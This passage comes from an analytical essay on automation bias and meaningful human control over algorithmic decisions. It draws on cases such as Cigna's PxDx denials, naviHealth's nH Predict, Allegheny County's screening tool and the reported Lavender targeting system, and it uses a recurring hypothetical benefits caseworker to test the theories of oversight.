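As the review points out, these numbers don't transfer directly to a hospital, because the suggestions were simulated and a product that got 12 out of 40 wrong would be unusually bad. But the problem is not new. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020) cites 2004 research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33 to 48 percent of cases.

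### Cognitive surrender

In recent work on chatbots, the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave describe "cognitive surrender," which is close to automation bias. It means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that the answer displaces both the person's intuition and their deliberation. The term is part of their "Tri-System" theory of thinking. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, and Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system, which does its part of the reasoning outside the person's head. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* presents the theory as a way to understand how physicians respond to AI advice.

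The term "surrender" describes some failures better than others. If Ruth reads "income above the limit" and never asks whether that seems right for a man with one part-time job, she has surrendered the question. The term fits less well for the physicians who had to answer first, because they listened, decided and recorded a judgment before some of them gave it up. A remedy that only makes people think before they see the AI's answer may therefore reduce surrender but still leave them unable to keep a correct opinion.

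### Why explanations often fail to help

Asking the machine for its reasons doesn't always help a reviewer catch a mistake, because a wrong answer can come with a good explanation. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people who weren't physicians judged medical cases with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, fluent explanations produced the largest drop in accuracy, about 21 percent. The explanations made the answers seem more reasonable, which helps only when the answers are right.

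Visual explanations of an AI's output can also fail to help reviewers catch its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states diagnosed cases of acute respiratory failure from written notes and chest X-rays. Some worked with AI models that the researchers had deliberately biased. These models made the clinicians less accurate, and images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on did little to prevent this.

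An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check it against something other than the machine. "The claimant's income exceeds the limit for his household" only restates the result, though it sounds like a reason. A list of the payslips, with dates and amounts, is less fluent but much easier to prove wrong, because Ruth would see the same payslip listed twice.

### When reviewers catch errors, and when they trust too little

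Some of Skitka's students followed every wrong instruction the aid gave them, but most did not. Even with an AI that was always wrong, the physicians in the heart-sound experiment rejected its advice more often than they accepted it. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought that the aid gave wrong directions more often also made fewer errors. (Her discussion states this relationship backwards, but her correlations are clear.)

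The best contrary evidence comes from the Columbia research, in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, whereas experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment. This may be because general experience matters less than skill at the particular task. Only about one in nine of the physicians in the heart-sound study were cardiologists, and on average the group rated its own ability to interpret heart sounds as middling. If so, an expert who knows the work well can be a safeguard, but an impressive job title is not good evidence of that expertise.

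People also reject machine outputs that are correct. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who frequently dismissed accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and accepted wrong ones that matched what they already believed. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment also rejected some correct outputs. On the first ten recordings, the AI was right 90 percent of the time and the physicians 81 percent, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

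Telling reviewers to be more suspicious is therefore only a partial answer. It would prevent some wrong approvals but cause some wrong overrides, and a wrong override can also make a claimant lose his flat. The better aim is trust calibration, which *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* defines as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the recommendation. This is hard to do one case at a time, because Ruth usually has to scrutinise a recommendation to find out whether it is accurate.

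### A failure that comes with the job

An employer who asks someone to approve the outputs of a usually reliable machine can predict that the reviewer will approve some of its mistakes, although not which ones. If the agency replaced Ruth with another competent person, the number of wrong approvals might rise or fall, but it would be very unlikely to reach zero. To that extent, her failure of attention comes from the role, and the people who designed the role share responsibility for it. They can hardly call it unforeseeable, because the research on how such reviews fail is almost thirty years old. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

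People in the same role behave differently, so the role doesn't explain everything. Skitka's students followed anywhere from none to all of the wrong instructions, and those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. If Ruth stopped opening files because she had decided that accuracy was the software's job, she is partly responsible for the failure.

An individual reviewer is badly placed to notice that a machine has got worse, which is a different task from catching a single mistake. Ruth sees one letter at a time, while the agency could see that refusals had doubled since the last software update. Schlicker and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, suggesting that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability with physicians, partly because they can monitor results across many patients.

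An agency can't assume that Ruth will catch more of the software's mistakes because her name is on each letter and she knows she will take the blame. Mosier and colleagues tested something similar on their pilots by varying how accountable the experiment made them for their performance, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable regardless did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable.

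## How rules and workplaces reduce review to a signature

Ruth may reject any letter, but whether she does depends on how much time she has, what she can see in the file, what consequences she faces for rejecting it, and whether a superior can overrule her. Her managers control all of these and can change any of them without altering the approval step or her job title. Some of the best-documented examples come from American health insurers, because journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers have obtained their internal records.

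### Cigna's bulk denials

The simplest way to reduce a review to a signature is to leave no time for it. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described a system called PxDx at Cigna, a large health insurer. Software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna would pay for the procedure. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went into a batch for a company doctor to deny. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

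That is about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 claims. Ruth's two minutes and 24 seconds is 120 times as long as each claim got. Nobody can even open a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can't have considered these claims one by one. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting fifty took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures so that Cigna can pay doctors faster. It also said that the check denies nobody care because it happens after treatment. The patient may still get the bill, however. Part of Cigna's defense is reasonable, because a computer is better than a doctor at matching two codes, and if the list is right, a doctor's reading would rarely change the result. But then the doctor's signature seems to have no purpose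 unless somebody expects a doctor to have made the decision.

Cigna members suing over the system allege in their complaint a pace of about one denial a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. On 30 October 2026, they asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

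### nH Predict and Frances Walter

Most workplaces are less blunt than this. The tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. It compares her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of about six million earlier patients. Its maker, naviHealth, manages this kind of care for insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

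Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the tool in 2023, in four articles that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. The first begins with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. In June 2019 nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to medical notes from the time, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she couldn't dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. She spent her life savings while she fought the denial. More than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

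Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director reviewed Walter's case and wrote that she had recovered too well to qualify any longer, citing the 16.6-day estimate. Her records suggested otherwise, which makes it harder to believe that the director reached this conclusion from them and cited the estimate only as support. That remains possible, though, so the citation doesn't prove that the director deferred to the estimate.

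Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth, and her denial came a year before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, so the staff targets that STAT later uncovered can't explain it. Automation bias might explain it, or some pressure at naviHealth that nobody has documented.

### A target of one percent

Case managers at naviHealth, whom the company also calls care coordinators, work most closely with nH Predict. Most are nurses and therapists. They talk to patients and nursing homes, collect the records and run the algorithm. Then they either press for more care or recommend that a physician deny it.

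Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that naviHealth expected case managers to keep their patients' stays in 2022 within 3 percent of the days the algorithm predicted. For 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1 percent. The company calculated the figure across patients, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays were supposed to be less than 101 days.

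Averaging across patients lets an early discharge offset a late one, but a 1 percent margin still leaves little room. One case manager told STAT about having 27 patients, and 40 in a bad week. If the algorithm gives each of 27 patients 17 days, the total is 459 days, and 1 percent of that is about four and a half days. A single patient who needs an extra week exceeds that margin.

Chance alone would also make the target hard to hit. Suppose the estimates are right on average and each patient typically leaves about five days early or late, independently of the others. The total for 27 patients would then typically be off by about 26 days, more than five times the allowance. These random differences would matter less over a longer period, but the company tracked the figure monthly. Even a case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would miss the target in many months.

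The 2023 figure also counted short stays, including those of patients who quickly went back to hospital. A patient whose recovery went badly could therefore have improved a case manager's numbers.

Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case doesn't show that missing the target alone would get someone fired.

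UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or reward staff for doing so. It says the 1 percent target was one of several measures and came from company-wide data, and that supervisors would look more closely at the reasons if someone missed it. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a naviHealth spokesperson saying the predictions "are estimates only". That is hard to reconcile with a 1 percent tolerance, which is tighter than most people would demand of an estimate.

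Even by the company's account, a case manager could expect questions from a supervisor if she wanted more days for her patients, but not if she stuck to the estimate. That difference is enough to discourage disagreement, even if nobody forbids or punishes it. Some former staff also said that if they repeatedly tried to extend stays, managers asked whether they needed retraining.

The training materials also prepared case managers for objections from outside. If a nurse said that a patient was unsafe to leave, they were to answer that the estimate already allowed for the severity of such cases and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. The question is reasonable if the case manager will listen to the answer, but it puts the burden of proof on the nurse who has seen the patient, and some patients will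 always differ from the average of six million others.

### Information in one place, authority in another

UnitedHealth's main defence is that physicians make every denial. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that a care coordinator may approve care but may not deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether Medicare covers a stay refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician who reviews the patient's clinical information individually. New medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training.

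In principle, this is a better safeguard than the one in Ruth's office. Only a doctor can say no, so a coordinator acting alone can err only in the patient's favour. How well the safeguard works depends on what the doctor reads before saying no.

In 2021, naviHealth staff in at least two states complained that physician reviewers were cutting off coverage for patients who the staff thought plainly needed to stay. Two of the patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. When employees objected that one physician kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior clinical manager told STAT that the company knew of no such complaints and trained its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

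If the supervisor was right, only the physician had the authority to decide and only the case manager had the necessary information, so neither could have carried out a proper review alone. Each could honestly say that the other was responsible. Lynch used to tell angry families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision.

Case managers also lost some of their power to approve. Until November 2023, naviHealth required frontline staff to send certain requests straight to a physician, including most of those for permanent nursing home residents. One current and one former employee said the physicians usually denied them. The company disputed this and said such cases were complex enough to need a doctor, but it also said it didn't know its own denial rates. Without those rates, a company has little chance of noticing if its reviewers stop reviewing.

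The current employee said that after naviHealth lifted the restrictions, managers asked staff to log their approvals for nursing-home residents in a spreadsheet. The company's spokesperson was unaware of any such instruction. If managers did give it, the spreadsheet tracked approvals but not denials.

According to UnitedHealth Group, naviHealth had about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors by 2026, or roughly 16 coordinators per physician. We can't work out from this ratio how long a physician spends on a case, because it leaves out how many cases the coordinators refer. The evidence about the physicians comes largely from a handful of current and former employees, most of them anonymous, and from messages between colleagues. It is generally weaker than the evidence about the targets, which appear in company documents.

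### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The most repeated figure from their complaint, a 90 percent error rate, is actually the share of challenged denials that were later reversed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered points out. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. But if the 0.2 percent is right, almost no patient's objection reaches the company as an appeal.

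In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the accompanying duty of good faith, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The remaining case is about whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions on insurance claims, as UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members they would.

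In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over extensive records on whether the nH Predict tool was designed to replace physicians' judgment, and on how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The judge evidently thought a workplace's incentives bear on who really makes its decisions. She did not decide whether the tool determines coverage, which the two sides will argue later.

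The order also cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth brought in a whole company along with the algorithm, so stricter staff or rules could have caused it.

No court has yet decided whether the physicians made these decisions or only signed them. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that the parties were still arguing in August 2026 over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence.

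### Workers who answer for the AI

Insurers may be unusual, since they save money when a reviewer agrees with a denial. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers from a wider range of workplaces. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance, and five in management roles or under automated management. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, and every worker also demonstrated the system they used.

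They found AI in three roles. In healthcare it was an assistant. It flagged a possible bleed on a scan, for example, and the radiologist decided. In finance it was an arbiter that approved or refused a loan, and a banker told the customer. In the third role, as a manager, it assigned shifts or ranked candidates, and people were expected to go along with it.

The bankers were in the most uncomfortable position. One said of customers whose loans the system had refused, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had two clients in very similar situations, but only one got a loan, and the banker could only apologize to the other. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that had followed a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed what mattered in these cases, but it gave them little way to add the context or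 change the result.

Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record", the human through whom an institution answers for what its AI decided. They call the underlying problem accountability-authority asymmetry, in which a worker still answers for outcomes that the AI now decides. Unlike a moral crumple zone, this asymmetry doesn't require anything to have gone wrong. A banker can be in this position all day without an accident, although she'd be an obvious person to blame if one happened.

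The bankers were not quite ratifiers, because the loan decision took effect without their approval. Ruth does have the power to approve decisions, and her situation and that of naviHealth's case managers are more like that of the management group. A recruiting director in that group said that his team usually went with the AI's recommendation, and that choosing anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

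Lee and colleagues classed his system as a manager even though it only made recommendations. They based the category on whether the workplace treated disagreement as a normal part of the job or as something to justify. By that test, identical software could be an assistant in one office and a manager in another. A buyer can therefore learn very little about how much control the staff will have from a vendor's assurance that its product "only recommends."

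This is a small study, and the evidence for each role comes almost entirely from one sector, so Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the role from that of working in a bank or a hospital. They interviewed only the workers, who may remember the system as more rigid than it was. A bank's head of lending, for example, might have said that staff could escalate a hard case but seldom bothered. The interviews are good evidence that the asymmetry exists and of what it's like, but not of how common it is.

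### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules meant to protect the public can produce the same empty approval as pressure from employers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for a human to oversee algorithmic decisions. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

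Green first argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging how accurate an algorithm is and which of its outputs to override. He then argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a bad algorithm easier to adopt without making it safe. A council that would have refused to let error-prone software decide on benefits may agree once it hears that a caseworker will check every case. The errors continue, and when one is discovered, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker, whose job was to catch it.

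This would make the human in the loop worse than useless, because the council might otherwise have said no. It's a strong argument against policies that require only that a human be present, most of which Ruth's agency could satisfy today. Whether it holds more generally depends on what would have happened without the policy. If the agency would have bought the software anyway and run it with no reviewer, even a poor reviewer could be an improvement, as may have been true of Michigan's fraud findings. Green would rather make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it, which would avoid the choice between a poor reviewer and none.

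His first claim is also more open to dispute than the second. Much of the evidence that people oversee algorithms badly comes from experiments with students, online volunteers, or professionals working outside their normal setting. It's hard to tell from these experiments whether people are unable to catch a machine's errors or whether their circumstances get in the way.

### When staff did correct bad scores

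A software fault in Pennsylvania provided a test outside the laboratory. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since 2016 a tool has given its call screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, and the screeners decide whether the county should investigate. For a time, a glitch made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners who didn't know about the fault saw scores that were too high or too low.

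In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault to study how screeners responded to wrong scores. They worked out what the tool should have shown for each report and compared it with what the screeners saw and did. The screeners paid attention to the tool, and their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

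The "right" score in this study is only what the tool would have estimated with the correct inputs, so it doesn't show which children were in danger. Screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they may still have followed many of them. The study also covered only one county, whose screeners may have been better than most.

Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that people can't do this work. The screeners had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information. The tool gave them only a number, and they made the decision themselves, whereas Ruth receives a finished letter. Needing a supervisor's approval made it harder to disagree with the score, but evidently they still did.

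According to STAT's sources, naviHealth's case managers also noticed mistakes, and they noted in writing when patients were still on intravenous antibiotics. But while a screener in Allegheny County who thought a score was wrong could act on that judgment, if necessary with a supervisor's agreement, the case managers could only put their objections in the file and hope that the physician would read them.

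## What meaningful human control requires of a reviewer

"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for control that goes beyond a formal right to object. It comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Allegheny County's call screeners seem to have had a good deal of this control, and naviHealth's case managers very little.

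### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The idea was that humans should keep control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Governments took up the phrase in UN talks that began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Denmark said that all use of force must stay under meaningful human control, and by November 2015 nine states wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2023 the convention's members told a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement by consensus and report to a review conference in November 2026.

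Nobody had properly defined "meaningful human control" when the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the point that a human's presence in the loop isn't enough. The person may be able to influence only a less important part of the process, or may lack the information or options to do anything useful. One example they cite is a person whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on.

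### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process behind her decision responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble outside, know that she ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. Her decision process doesn't respond well enough to a reason she accepts, so she isn't responsible in the way another bystander would be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to a whole arrangement of people and machines.

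Their first condition is tracking. A system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change the system's behaviour. It has to respond both to the relevant facts and to what the relevant people would want done about them. If there are children at a target, for example, the system must detect them, and if their presence gives the commander a reason to call off the attack, the system must call it off.

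A record of correct results doesn't prove tracking, because the condition also covers cases that haven't come up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and seemed to do it perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not. The classifier relied on the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

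The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and must also understand that others can legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. A weapon fails this condition if its programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one person meets both requirements, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

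Tracing can also lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. By similar reasoning, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check reasonably easy. If Ruth asks how the software adds up income and the vendor refuses to tell her, the vendor has failed in that duty.

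In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied tracking to cars that can switch between manual and automated driving, and found that "relevant reasons" can mean very different things. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises their distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons are close to a particular action, such as the reason to brake now for a pedestrian. Distal reasons are broader and further away in time, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car could respond perfectly to every pedestrian and junction and still drive in a way that defeats the plan.

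### Four conditions for the reviewer

Tracking and tracing are conditions on a system and the people around it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for the person doing the oversight, who is effective only if she meets all four. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing.

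| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How she could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that makes a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The stop button doesn't work, or nobody takes account of what she does |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know how to avert it | A warning leaves her only seconds to react |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task | The job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander |
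| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | A racist who oversees university admissions overrides high rankings for applicants of colour |

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only seems to influence the system. An unattractive choice can still be real. For example, a worker who can halt a production line has causal power even if everyone would be furious with her for using it.

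They hold that meeting the first three conditions makes someone morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. On this view, a reviewer who fails any of those three conditions isn't morally responsible for the result, though whether that excuses her from all blame is open to dispute.

### What a bare approval step gives Ruth

Suppose the agency requires nothing of Ruth except her approval. The software counted one payslip twice for the man who lost his flat. Another claimant really has two payslips, each for that same amount. The first man is entitled to support and the second is not, but both get the same letter of refusal. The software tracks the total of the entries in the file, which is usually but not always the claimant's income. If Ruth opened the payslips, she would treat the two men differently. But if she reads only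 the letters, she will approve both, and the office as a whole will fail to track the difference, just as the software does.

The letters can also miss distal reasons. Housing support presumably exists to help people on low incomes keep their homes. If a one-off payment puts a claimant slightly over the limit for a month, refusing him may follow the rule but defeat its purpose. A draft that gives only his income and the limit doesn't prompt Ruth to ask about this.

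The office also fails the tracing condition, much as the programmers and commanders do. The vendor's engineers may know how the software handles duplicate payslips but think the agency's staff make the decisions. Ruth knows claimants will hold her responsible, since her name is on the letters, but she doesn't know about the duplicates. Her approval can't satisfy the condition by itself, though a manager who understood the software and accepted responsibility for its results could.

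Ruth has causal power under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, because a letter she rejects doesn't go out. This puts her in a stronger position than the bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed, who could only explain a refusal. Her main problem is epistemic access, because nothing in the draft shows that the payslip was counted twice.

Ruth could have opened the file for any one letter, but not for all 200. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and a glance takes 30 seconds. In an eight-hour day she can then check 40 letters properly if she only glances at the other 160, and she has to choose the 40 before she knows which letters are wrong. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select the outputs that most need review. That would help here only if the selection software didn't make the same mistake about payslips.

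Ruth may also lack enough self-control in the sense Sterz and colleagues use, since few people could give 200 similar letters their full attention every day. Her intentions are probably good, but the quota gives her a second aim that conflicts with careful checking. They warn that such role conflicts can make a reviewer's intentions unfit for the job.

Accountability can backfire. If Ruth has to file a report only when she overrides the software, and she doubts she could explain herself well enough, she may approve a letter she believes is wrong. An agency could reduce this effect by sometimes asking reviewers to explain approvals too.

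The employer can also improve a reviewer's intentions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* lists a well-designed job as one thing that helps a reviewer, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that motivating and satisfying work makes appropriate intentions more likely.

The conditions are defined separately but may affect one another in practice. In an experiment on human oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt both less causally connected to a drone crash and less knowledgeable than those with a meaningful choice. They did not necessarily know less, but a reviewer who feels that she has no say and doesn't understand the case is unlikely to look for more information.

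So the approval step gives Ruth causal power, but the other three conditions depend on how the agency organises the work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control. Ruth's real power to reject letters may make the illusion more convincing, because an auditor who found that she rejects three letters a week could reasonably conclude that she reads them.

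### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The hardest reported case comes from warfare, the field in which the phrase "meaningful human control" began. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in April that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to the extract published by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had selected someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

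Common Dreams quotes similar testimony from an intelligence officer identified as B., who approved dozens of targets a day and felt that a human added nothing to the process beyond a stamp of approval. B. also said that officers had done checks at first, so their review seems to have become less thorough over time, as Ruth's might after 500 correct letters.

The Israeli army denies this account in a statement last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024). It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It says that an analyst must always identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must then assess the expected harm to civilians in that particular case before deciding whether to strike. It also says that nobody may rely on the database alone.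 In its first response, reported by The Washington Times (2024), the army denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

The officers and the army disagree about whether the human review met the tracking condition. Suppose Lavender marked a man who had nothing to do with any armed group. By the officers' account, the reviewer would have approved him because he was a man, without considering anything else about him. By the army's account, an analyst would have examined the intelligence independently and found that he wasn't a lawful target. If the officers are right, the human approval did almost nothing to distinguish fighters from civilians, but if the army is right, the analysts had a substantial part of what meaningful human control requires.

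The two accounts are partly compatible, because the army mostly describes what its procedures require, the sources describe what officers did, and officers under pressure can ignore a good procedure. But Abraham reports that the army itself allowed officers to adopt the lists without thorough checks, and the army's statement contradicts this.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the army gives access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The sources of the claims are anonymous, and the army has an obvious interest in denying what they say. Useful evidence would include how often reviewers rejected a marked person, and how often they opened the underlying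 intelligence before approving one.

Twenty seconds is about a seventh of the time Ruth has, and the stakes are far higher. But more time alone wouldn't have solved the problem the sources describe, because an officer who spent two minutes checking that a target was male would have been no better at telling whether he was a civilian.

Lavender also shows a weakness in rules that apply only to fully autonomous weapons. Even by the most critical account, a human approved each target, so a ban on weapons that select and attack people without further human intervention might not have covered it.

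### A phrase that opposed parties can share

Almost everybody in the weapons debate can endorse meaningful human control, partly because they mean different things by it. Roorda, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, argues that commanders can keep enough control over an autonomous weapon by following NATO's existing targeting procedures before they deploy it. Peter Asaro, a critic of such weapons, thinks a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, so Roorda could accept a weapon that Asaro wants governments to prohibit.

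Tracking and tracing make the phrase more precise, since they at least give the two sides something to investigate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person close to the event, but they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider first, including whether civilians may be present, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Evidence about what commanders know could help to resolve this disagreement.

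The concept of meaningful human control doesn't resolve disagreements about values. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may dispute which reasons are relevant and whose reasons a system should track. Two people could agree on every fact about Ruth's office and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control, because one cares about the income limit and the other about keeping people housed. On almost any reading, the concept rules out some arrangements, such as having a person push a button by reflex. It is therefore useful for rejecting the worst forms of review, but much less useful for choosing between a quota of 40 and a quota of 80.

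### Control without the reviewer

Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but these can come from designers, programmers, lawmakers or commanders instead of the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an automated car that can't interact safely with cyclists. Planners could keep it under control by giving it a separate lane, without anyone in the car doing anything. Similarly, the agency could make the software reject duplicate payslips. This would protect the man's flat better than asking Ruth to look harder, but it would give her no more control.

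This is a good reason not to insist that every reviewer have full control. It also means an agency could truthfully say its software is under meaningful human control while Ruth has hardly any. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that it is always relative to a particular person or group and a particular level. The agency may control its budget and processing times, while Ruth may not be able to reliably send out only correct letters. A claim about control should therefore name the person who has it, and any blame for a failure of control should start with that person.

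Lavender's critics make a similar point about commanders. Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), argue that such systems are meant to find more targets, not to refine the selection. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The army rejects such accusations.

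If these critics are right, the system may have been under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, for military advantage. They conclude that both conditions hold, since the weapon does what she wants and she understands what it does. Meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable. In such a case, their account correctly identifies the commander as responsible, even if an officer like B. approved every target.

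### How much control is enough

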